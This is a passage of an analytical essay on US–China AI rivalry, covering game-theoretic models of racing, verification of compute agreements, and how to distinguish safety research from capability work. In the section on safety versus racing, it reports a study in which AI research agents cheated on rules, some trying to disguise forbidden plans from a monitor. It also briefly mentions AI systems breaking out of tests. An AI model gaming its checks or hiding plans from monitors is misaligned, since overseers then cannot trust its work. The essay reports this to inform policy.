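"Human control" can mean several things, and only some of them concern a system that escapes its makers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both presidents wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. A government could want that simply to keep its own officers in charge of its weapons.

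Scientists have been more explicit. In July 2025 a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Shanghai and called for measures to keep advanced AI under human control. Other Chinese specialists emphasise more immediate dangers. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that governments could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for deliberate escalation, and that small groups might gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had.

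The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025 under the slogan "Winning the Race". The plan acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier systems were poorly understood and called for research on controlling them, but treated this mainly as a reliability problem.

Trump went much further in the other direction on 14 September 2026. He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax and wrote, "I am the Hoax Buster," according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He also said that the United States must not lose the AI race to China, and that the only guardrails it needed were a smart president and the country itself, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026). Taken at face value, these statements match the unworried government in the table, which puts the risk near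 zero and strongly wants to win.

Within two weeks Trump's own administration had agreed to talks on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). (Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence", so the term's use in an official text doesn't mean the writers had AI beyond human ability in mind.) After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails". But they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, and Trump still opposed strong regulation, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders' approaches that day as contrasting.

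Trump had moved from denying the danger to accepting some precautions, but that doesn't show that his estimate of the risk had passed any threshold for giving up a race. With the payoff from catastrophe set at −10, a precaution that cut the risk from 5% to 4% would be worth about 0.1. A president who put the risk at 5% would accept the precaution if its drawbacks came to less than that, but would still race against a rival that held back.

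### Whether Beijing means it

Xi's remarks matter to Washington only if they reflect what China would do. One reason to take them seriously is the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, technical guidance for China's own developers that the committee first issued two years before the 2026 summits. It warns them about loss of control, which the government would have little reason to do if it thought the risk was a foreign fantasy. State media have taken the same position. Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* (2026) calls the risks "inherently shared by all humanity" and says no single country can resolve them. The stag hunt depends on a similar premise.

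Sceptics can answer that China gives up nothing by making such statements. If the United States is ahead, China gains from American restraint whether or not it fears AI, so a government planning to catch up would say the same things. The appeals for safety also come with requests that would help China compete. In September Xi asked the two countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", and American limits on chip sales are the most obvious example of such guarding.

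Some Chinese commentary also treats safety talks as part of the rivalry. Asia Times reports that state media and commentators attributed American interest in an AI summit to fear that China was gaining an advantage. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*).

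These suspicions mirror American ones. Each side can explain the other's talk of danger as a trick to slow it down, and the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports in its headline that each sees the other as the problem. Beijing could distrust American motives and still worry about AI. A government that feared both losing control of AI and being contained would say all of these things, but so would one that feared only containment. The framework is the best evidence against the second reading because it was not addressed mainly to Washington. It suggests that Chinese officials take the possibility of losing control seriously, but it doesn't show whether Xi would give up a lead because of it.

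### What could bring the estimates together

Shared evidence can bring estimates closer if both sides agree on what it means. With the payoffs used above, a government that puts the risk at 5% would pass the 9% threshold after seeing evidence that is about twice as likely if a race ends in catastrophe as if it doesn't. For a government that starts at 1%, the evidence would have to be ten times as likely, and for one that starts at 0.1%, a hundred times.

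The evidence could also be reassuring. If joint tests gave results three times as likely in a safe world as in a dangerous one, a government at 20% would fall to about 8% and would now race against a rival that held back. Agreement about the risk helps restraint only if the agreed figure is high enough. (If the tests are right, of course, less restraint may be what the situation calls for.)

People often disagree about what the evidence means. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks examining each other's arguments. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was still about 0.1%. The participants were volunteers with time to read and no national interest at stake, so governments might well find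 it harder to agree.

Incidents may persuade people more than arguments do. In the summer of 2026, AI systems broke out of tests. That September, 93% of those polled at a Yale School of Management event for chief executives said AI safety threats were real, according to the Global Times editorial. Without an earlier poll of the same people, nobody can say how much the incidents changed their minds. Trump's "hoax" post came the same week as the event, so the incidents had evidently not persuaded him.

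Shared incident reports would at least give both governments the same facts. The comparison with disease in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) is useful because a country can warn others about an outbreak without admitting hostile intent. But an AI incident may reveal what a secret system can do, which gives a government a reason to keep quiet. Berkowitz also points out that the channel agreed in September doesn't specify which incidents call for its use or what each side would have to disclose.

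Shared scientific reports reveal fewer secrets. The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 with an advisory panel nominated by about 30 countries, including the United States and China, gave governments a shared account of the research. It also recorded that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. Governments can agree on the evidence in such a report and still disagree about how worried to be, and no study has yet shown that this one brought the American and Chinese governments' estimates of the risk closer together.

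Thorbecke proposes a more modest aim for the official talks, which is to show each side enough of what the other fears and is doing about it that suspicion stops being an excuse for reckless acceleration. That could help even if nobody's estimate of the danger changed. In the example where Washington and Beijing both fear a 20% risk, Washington races because it sees a 65% chance that Beijing has misread it. If talks brought this chance below 60%, restraint would become the better choice for Washington.

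## Detecting a breach in time

Two governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still check on each other. Inspection deters cheating in a prisoner's dilemma by making discovery likely, while in a stag hunt it gives each government confidence that its rival is complying. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) counts both deterrence and confidence-building among the purposes of verification, along with warning the other parties of a breach so that they can respond.

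### How likely discovery has to be

Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the rival discovers a secret breach early enough to respond. A government that cheats gets T if the rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does find out, it races too, and the cheat ends up with P. Cheating is therefore worth (1 − d)T + dP on average, and complying is worth R. The government complies when:

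d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), which examines how inspectors might find secret data centres, states the same condition differently. Evasion is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught times the penalty is less than the chance of escape times the gain. Here the gain is T − R and the penalty is R − P.

The table gives the minimum detection probability in the LessWrong model, with a safe win worth 1 and catastrophe worth −10.

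| Feared risk | Losing is worth −1 | Losing is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 30% |
| 3% | 69% | 23% |
| 5% | 47% | 16% |
| 7% | 25% | 8% |
| 9% | 1% | under 1% |

Greater fear of catastrophe can therefore make up for weaker inspection. In the first column, a government that puts the risk at 1% will cheat unless inspectors would catch it nine times out of ten. At 5%, inspectors who catch half of all breaches are enough to deter it, and at 9% almost any inspection is enough.

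Fear of losing also helps deter cheating, because a side caught cheating has to run a race it might lose. In a stag hunt, the same fear makes agreement harder, because each side needs more confidence that the other will cooperate.

A government may doubt that its rival will comply even when it knows the rival has good reason to. If it holds back and the rival cheats, it gets P if it discovers the breach in time and S if it doesn't. Suppose each side has the same chance, d, of catching the other in time. In the LessWrong model, the required confidence is then multiplied by 1 − d. At a feared risk of 10%, for example, it falls from 90% to 45% if d is 50%, and to 9% if d is 90%.

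At a feared risk of 5%, the old formula gives a required confidence of 190%, so no amount of trust would make restraint worthwhile. A 50% chance of detection lowers the figure to 95%, and an 80% chance lowers it to 38%. Detection above the minimum therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, just as greater fear does. The rivals still have to trust each other, but they need less trust as detection improves.

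False alarms raise the minimum. If a complying government had a 10% chance of setting off a race anyway because its rival misread the evidence, the minimum at a 5% feared risk would go from 47% to 53%.

### How late is too late

A single detection probability leaves out how long detection takes. In the base model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, rivals see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag, so that each firm keeps a new AI system internal for a fixed time and its rival learns of the system only when the firm releases it.

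A firm that breaks an agreement to pace gains a lead by racing while its rival is still pacing. When the rival detects the breach, it races too, but it never catches up, because neither firm can go faster than full speed. The lead stays at (1 − g) times the time the rival took to detect the breach, where g is the speed at which safety advances and full speed is 1.

If the hazard above the safety level is constant, the result depends on the same two cutoffs as before:

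- Below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last, however short the lag.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than a certain limit.
- At (1 − g)α or above, pacing can last with any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even in secret.

With the earlier values (α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and pacing is worth 0.4. Write k for the hazard plus 1.5, and t for the lag. Secret racing is then worth:

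1/k − (1/k − 1/(k + 0.5)) × e^(−kt)

This grows with the lag, and the limit is the lag at which it reaches 0.4. The table gives the limit for two possible lengths of the model's time unit.

| Hazard | Longest lag, in units | If a unit is ten years | If a unit is one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 10.5 months | 1 month |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 years | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6 years | 7 months |

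At a hazard of 0.8, a firm that races in secret for 0.35 units of time gains a lead that keeps its profits about 19% higher than if the two firms were level, which is just enough to make up for the danger.

The faster AI advances, the sooner inspectors have to find a breach, unless the danger is great enough to deter secret racing by itself. Inspectors can be slow if a unit is ten years, but they may have only weeks if it is one year, because progress is then ten times as fast.

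In the model, the lag also delays the profits and danger from a new system. The limits would be the same if both began immediately and only the rival's detection of the breach were delayed. But an AI system could escape control before its release, while it earned nothing. That risk would make cheating less attractive, so pacing could survive a somewhat longer lag.

Discovering a breach late does more harm when one side can win outright. In the repeated RAND example, AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. If a side that cheats has only one round before its rival responds, an agreement holds when the shared cost of acceleration is above 2.4. If it has three rounds, AGI has a 27% chance of arriving in that time, and the cost must be above 6.5. With ten rounds, the cost must be above 15.6, approaching the 24 needed when rivals cannot respond at all.

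### Finding hidden chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes between building an unauthorised data centre and carrying out unauthorised training. Inspectors have to find chips to detect the data centre, and have to know what chips are doing to detect the training.

Chips are easier to find than algorithms or data, because they are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. As Harack and colleagues point out, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the chips themselves. Nobody can prove directly that a country has no secret data centre, but if inspectors know roughly how many chips exist, each one they find leaves fewer that could be hidden.

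*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project, which has proposed an agreement between the United States and China, is more optimistic. It thinks the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about the proposal. If the total is 20.2 million, that would leave about 300,000 unaccounted for.

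Those chips would matter less if they were scattered in small numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that investigators could not completely rule out a hidden site with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though it would be hard to conceal. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that a 20,000-chip site needs about 30 megawatts. At that rate, 100,000 chips would need about 150 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether a state might put such facilities on the seabed, and how sound, heat or visual surveillance might reveal them.

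A careful cheat might instead spread its chips across many ordinary buildings. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* counts roughly 235,000 sites in the United States that could hide an "island" of 16 chips. The paper calculates that if 130 of these sites held one, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

That probability must cover more than one year. Each random visit has a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding an island, so 3,000 visits a year have about an 81% chance of finding at least one. Reaching 95% would take about 5,400 visits, or nearly two years at that rate. If a year was soon enough, an 81% chance would still deter a government that put the risk at 5%, but not one that put it at 1%.

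Intelligence agencies and employees who disclose what they know could supplement random inspections. Agencies can monitor power supplies and construction, intercept messages and recruit spies. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests adding whistleblower programmes and other incentives for people to reveal hidden data centres. If random inspections had a 34% chance of exposing a project in time, and intelligence and whistleblowers each had a 40% chance, the three together would have a 76% chance, assuming they worked independently. The combined chance would be lower if a project that was good at evading one method was also good at evading the others, as it might be.

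Intelligence also has a political weakness. A government that learns of a breach from a spy may keep quiet to protect the spy, and it will persuade few other governments if it cannot show its evidence. Harack and colleagues therefore expect intelligence to play a supporting role, by catching false or incomplete declarations.

### Knowing what the chips are doing

A satellite can show how big a data centre is, but the same chips can train a new system or run an old one. To find out which, inspectors need cooperation from the country they are inspecting. Harack and colleagues describe a way for that country to prove what its chips have done without revealing its secrets:

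1. As the chips work, trusted hardware makes a short code from the data and software they use. The code, called a cryptographic commitment, fixes what the data was but does not reveal it.
2. The country later brings the data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and both guard.
3. The centre checks the data against the code, so the country cannot substitute an innocent training run for a forbidden one.
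4. The centre runs tests that both sides have agreed on, and reports only whether the work followed the rules.

Some leading chips already have features that could produce these codes, but both sides would have to inspect the equipment and then monitor it for tampering. Another option is to put new hardware in the network that connects the chips. Harack and colleagues think companies might design, build and install such hardware in as little as several months of focused work. New mechanisms inside the chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace a large share of those in use. Rivals would also find these mechanisms hard to trust, because checking the whole structure of an advanced chip destroys it.

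Human inspectors could start sooner. They could visit data centres and interview staff, but their host could mislead them, and they would remember any secrets they saw. Harack and colleagues propose using inspectors alongside hardware, or when an automated test gives an unclear result.

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. For example, they assumed that a state can train a large system across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise finds that states would need significant research before they could verify such rules with confidence. *Introducing Plan A* puts the technology for monitoring data centres one to two years away.

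No treaty has needed perfect inspection. When the US Senate was considering the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Secretary of State George Shultz testified, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Harack and colleagues ask how much a government should worry if it could monitor 80% of its rival's computing power perfectly and the rest not at all. The answer depends on what the rival could do with the unmonitored 20% before anyone noticed.

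### What shortens the warning

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear technology to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines its methods as a guide for AI governance. How often nuclear inspectors need to visit depends partly on the breakout time, roughly how long a state would need to build a weapon. Better algorithms shorten the breakout time for AI because they let a cheat do more with the same chips.

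Suppose the network of 130 islands needs a year to produce a dangerous system. Inspectors making 3,000 random visits a year have an 81% chance of finding it first. If better algorithms cut the time to three months, the inspectors make only 750 visits in that time, and their chance falls to 34%. At a feared risk of 5%, deterrence requires a 47% chance of detection, so 3,000 visits a year would no longer be enough. To restore the 81% chance, inspectors would have to make 12,000 visits a year.

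An agreement could slow this down by restricting research as well as chips. But a new algorithm would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a new data centre, and a cheat could also use methods that others had published.

Unreleased systems cause a different delay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inspectors who test only public products would miss systems that a state or company uses privately, including for unsafe research. A rival may therefore judge a company's progress from a product that the company's engineers have already surpassed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, and give the research organisation METR as an example. An evaluator who reported progress as it happened would shorten or remove the delay, so firms could keep an agreement at lower levels of danger.

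Companies would need a reason to let the evaluators in. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that a government could offer access to energy and better security in return for information about internal systems. That would inform the company's own government, but a foreign rival would learn something only if that government passed the information on and the rival believed it.

Automation could also make whistleblowing less likely. If each of 200 people on a secret project had an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 63%. If AI systems did most of the work and the project needed only 20 people, that chance would fall to about 10%.

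The two sides would negotiate some of the delay. Harack and colleagues note that a government under inspection may want to hold back its data so that any secrets in it are out of date when inspectors run their tests. The other side will want the data quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay of a few months could be harmless or fatal to the agreement, depending on how fast AI is advancing and how dangerous it is.

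A government that discovers a breach also needs time to respond. It could return to the race quickly if it had kept its chips and engineers at work on permitted systems, but it might need years if it had dismantled its data centres. A stricter agreement can therefore require earlier warning.

### The cost of being watched

Governments might reject inspections that would work. As Katzke and Futerman recount, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors need enough access to show that a state is complying, but if they see too much, they may learn things that would help an enemy attack it. If no level of access is both sufficient and safe, states will put up with an arms race.

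Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned to attack his regime. An AI inspector who recorded the location of every chip might likewise give a rival a list of targets.

Negotiators sometimes deal with the problem by leaving out whatever is hardest to inspect. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty did not cover underground tests, which would have needed intrusive verification. An AI agreement that covered the largest data centres but not secret military ones would have a similar gap.

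Katzke and Futerman accept that the trade-off probably rules out arms control for AI in general, because armies and businesses will use the same systems everywhere. They think superintelligence is different. Since nobody has built it, no army or industry depends on it yet, and inspectors could monitor its development without seeing much else. This assumes that inspectors can recognise such a project. States could make inspection easier by keeping the chips that train new systems separate from those that run military ones. Satellites can already detect the construction of very large data centres, so inspecting them would tell rivals little new.

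This answer is much weaker if a cheater can train a system across many small sites, as Harack and colleagues assume. Inspectors would then have to look inside ordinary buildings, some of them sensitive. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that distributed training or much better algorithms would make control harder.

They also argue that inspection can be far from perfect, because the confidence a state needs in its rival falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This holds when the gap widens because catastrophe looks more likely or more terrible, but not when it widens because defeat looks worse. In the LessWrong model at a feared risk of 20%, lowering the value of losing from −1 to −5 widens the gap from 2 to 3.6 but raises the required confidence from 40% to 67%. A government that dreads domination by its rival may therefore want very good inspection even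 if it would gain a great deal from an agreement.

Their point that states would give up some secrets for a valuable enough agreement is stronger. If losing is again worth −1, a government that puts the risk at 1% gains only 0.1 by moving from mutual racing to mutual restraint, so it would refuse any inspection that reduced its security by more than that. Inspectors would also need to watch this government most closely. One that puts the risk at 20% would accept a loss of up to 2 and needs less inspection, because it would not cheat on a complying rival even if nobody were watching.

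Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. For military chips, Harack and colleagues suggest putting small data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect and seal a container, and its owner could then hide it anywhere, as long as the container kept sending proof of what its chips were doing. They call the idea speculative. A rival might be able to locate the container from its signals, and the owner would have to bring it back for another inspection whenever it needed repairs.

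### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of enforcement that needs no agreement. A state that saw a rival seeking dominance through AI could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. If every leading state expected this, none would have much reason to seek dominance. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

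Sabotage could deter a government that barely fears AI. At a feared risk of 1%, the threat of a renewed race is a weak deterrent because mutual racing is only 0.1 worse than mutual restraint, so inspectors have to catch 90% of breaches. If discovery instead led to sabotage that was certain to stop the project and did damage worth 1 to the cheating government, catching 47% would be enough.

The threat of sabotage also has to be believable. If sabotage works, the saboteur avoids a race but risks a war. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% would be worse off by 2 in a mutual race than under mutual restraint, so it would choose sabotage if the expected harm from a war was less than 2. A government that puts the risk at 1% would do so only if that harm was less than 0.1. The threat is therefore most useful to a worried government facing an unworried rival, which is the case where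 fear of catastrophe alone does not produce restraint.

Katzke and Futerman had earlier treated the same kind of attack as one of the main dangers of a race. A strike meant to be limited might escalate. A state that feared an attack might also build its data centres underground or scatter them, which would make its project harder to detect.

A state that relies on sabotage also needs detection, because it cannot attack a project it has not found. Harack and colleagues doubt that intelligence alone can reliably show what a rival's chips are computing. The state might also attack a harmless project by mistake. Under a treaty, a suspicious government can ask to inspect a building before deciding how to respond.

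Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on superintelligence would need little enforcement. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In their view, once leaders understand how dangerous an arms race is, the prospect of conflict may be enough to keep them to an agreement. That is plausible for leaders who already prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Something else, such as the likelihood of losing the data centre, would have to deter a leader who thinks the danger is a hoax.

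## Telling safety and defensive work from racing

Suppose inspectors find every data centre in time and can see every chip, line of code and result inside. They still have to tell racing from work the agreement permits, such as safety research or defence, and often the same work is both.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, encountered a small version of this problem. They had AI agents invent training methods to make other AI models safer. The rules barred the agents from using data from the safety tests, and an AI monitor read their code before it ran. A later review, which also covered the agents' written reasoning, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent only reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan. One agent wanted training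 data that imitated a test, and reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. An agent that was following the rules might have produced much the same data. The review could draw on the agent's written reasoning, but inspectors in a foreign laboratory would seldom have such a frank record of the laboratory's intentions.

### Jervis's four worlds

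Jervis thought the security dilemma depended heavily on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to hold one's own. If outsiders can tell the weapons apart, peaceful states can recognise each other, get some warning of an attack, and agree to ban the weapons that attackers need.

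A line of forts is defensive because it protects a country and cannot cross a border, but most weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, yet in 1973 they covered Egypt's attack on Israel. At a disarmament conference between the world wars, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga argued that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that many weapons were clearly one or the other, even if nobody could draw a precise line between the two. Most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

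An offensive advantage raises T, the payoff from racing while the other side restrains itself, and lowers S, the payoff from restraint while the other side races. Suppose a government fears a 20% risk of catastrophe, and values catastrophe at −10 and mutual restraint at 0. If defence has the advantage, winning a race brings little and losing is bearable, so suppose winning (W) is worth 0.5 and losing (L) is worth −0.2. If offence has the advantage, suppose W is 2 and L is −5. T then rises from −1.6 to −0.4, and S falls from about −2.2 to −6. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, but the confidence a government needs in the other side's restraint before restraining itself rises from 15% to 88%. The risk threshold also rises, from about 5% to 17%, so a government that feared only a 10% risk would be in a stag hunt if defence had the advantage and a prisoner's dilemma if offence did.

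When racing is hard to tell apart from permitted work, a government learns less by watching its rival, although the payoffs don't change. Suppose a government is 60% sure that its rival is holding back, and its inspectors then report finding nothing forbidden. A rival that is holding back gets a clean report like this 95% of the time. If racing is easy to recognise, a racing rival gets one only 10% of the time, so a clean report raises the government's confidence to 93%. If racing looks much like permitted work, a racing rival gets one 80% of the time, and the government's confidence rises only to 64%.

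The table combines these figures with Jervis's description of each world.

| | Offence has the advantage (88% needed) | Defence has the advantage (15% needed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing is hard to recognise (64% confident)** | The government races. Jervis calls this world "doubly dangerous". | The government holds back. The security dilemma exists but is milder. |
| **Racing is easy to recognise (93% confident)** | The government holds back. Aggression is possible, but there is warning of it. | The government holds back. Jervis calls this world "doubly stable". |

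Jervis thought that Europe before the First World War resembled the doubly dangerous world, although trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. He argued that if leaders had understood this, they would have been in the doubly stable world. A false belief that offence has the advantage can therefore do as much harm as a true one.

He also argued that nuclear weapons have the same effect as a defensive advantage. Nobody can stop the missiles, but an attacker can expect destruction in return, so attacking makes no sense. If superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence, as some people think, offence would regain the advantage, and restraint would depend heavily on whether governments can recognise racing.

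### Safety research that makes systems stronger

Much of the work that makes AI safer also makes it more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at doing what users want.

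Safety testing has a similar side effect. To find the worst a system could do, testers look for ways to draw out its full ability. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models.

If safety scores rise whenever a model becomes more capable, a laboratory can build a stronger model and call the project safety research. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper of that name. They compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability and the computing power used in training.

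A fairer test of safety research is to improve a model's behaviour without making the model bigger. Chen and colleagues did this in 2026 with small, openly available models and ten kinds of failure, including deception, giving in to users' false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one Nvidia H200 chip. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result it closed, so a method that took a model from 40% to 70% on a benchmark closed half the gap. They combined several benchmarks so that a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve results on even one. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

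These results show that safety can improve without a larger model. They don't show that it can improve without any gain in capability, because the researchers rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions, but not methods that made it better. An inspector would need to check whether abilities had improved, including those that matter more in a race, such as hacking and AI research. Fixing some of the ten failures is also product development as well as safety work, because a model that makes things up, or that follows the letter of an instruction while ignoring what the user wants, is a worse product.

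The agents also make safety work harder to tell from racing, because in the main experiments they ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a powerful Anthropic model. On each of the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and each winning method was the best of about 150. But the agents cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. If automated research of this kind becomes normal, a country that gave up strong models would also give up much of its ability to study safety.

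Safety research might not require building stronger models, however. In a smaller trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 by a standard index. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. A researcher model evidently doesn't need to be stronger than the model it is improving, so governments could perhaps freeze capability and let existing systems do the safety research. It is still unclear how weak the researcher model could be.

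A frozen system could also help its owner race. The agents propose training methods, try them and build on whatever scores best. If somebody replaced the safety tests with tests of programming skill, the same agents could look for ways to make models more capable. To tell safety work from racing, an inspector would have to see which score the agents were trying to raise.

Safety research can also be an honest reason to want a stronger model. Chen and colleagues note that some failures first appear in the most capable systems, or were too minor to measure in weaker ones. A government could therefore sincerely say that it was building a more dangerous system to learn how such systems fail.

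### One tool for attack and defence

Anyone who finds a flaw in a piece of software can repair it or use it to break in, and the search looks the same in both cases. AI models that are good at finding flaws are therefore useful to both attackers and defenders.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch was unsure how much the model helped in practice with finding flaws.

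Finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. Exploiting them mostly helps attackers, though defenders also do it to learn which flaws are urgent. The clearest gain was therefore in exploitation, the more offensive half of the work, even though the programme's purpose was defensive. Anthropic could not separate defensive from offensive use by examining the tool, so it did so by choosing the users. This may well protect the users' software. But it would do little to reassure a foreign government, which cannot see what those users do with the model and knows that they could use it to attack without changing it.

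A repaired flaw is more like one of Jervis's forts, because it protects a system and threatens nobody. A model may favour the defence overall if defenders get it first and repair their software quickly, but it favours the offence if attackers get it, or one equally good, before most people have installed the repairs.

Under any agreement that permits defensive work, a government could ask to keep training ever better models to protect its networks. An inspector with full access could confirm that the models did protect them, but could not rule out that the government also wanted the models for attack, or as a step toward something much more capable.

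### Which technologies states have managed to control

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, examines how problems like this have affected arms control. They rate technologies on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on whether the two look alike, share a path of development and are deployed in similar ways, and on how quickly one can become the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is risky because the inspectors may learn a lot about things the agreement doesn't cover.

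Vaynman and Volpe applied these scales to 24 technologies, some of which changed over time, giving 29 cases. The table shows typical results.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: treaties with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on each side's own intelligence or on limited inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites since 1970: no new treaties |

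Long-range missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both military and civilian sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

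Peaceful spacecraft became harder to distinguish from weapons. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators kept asking for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that they would not use it as a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so more information about the shuttle's abilities would not have settled the dispute about its purpose.

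Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of their 29 cases strongly support their theory and that none contradicts it. But only five of the cases involve technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, a combination they call the "dead zone". For one of these, motor vehicles, they record neither agreements nor negotiations, so perhaps nobody wanted a treaty. States did ban another, biological weapons, though without any means of verification. The theory's prediction for AI therefore rests on only a few cases in which arms control failed.

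Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because any signs of military use would be deep inside a system's code, and a government that let inspectors read the code might expose many other military and commercial systems. They suggest that governments concentrate on what states do with AI rather than on which systems they have. This might work for AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power stations, where the victim can see the damage and respond, though, as they acknowledge, only after it is done. Responding afterwards would not help with a loss of control that ruins both sides, which governments have to prevent by limiting development itself.

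### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

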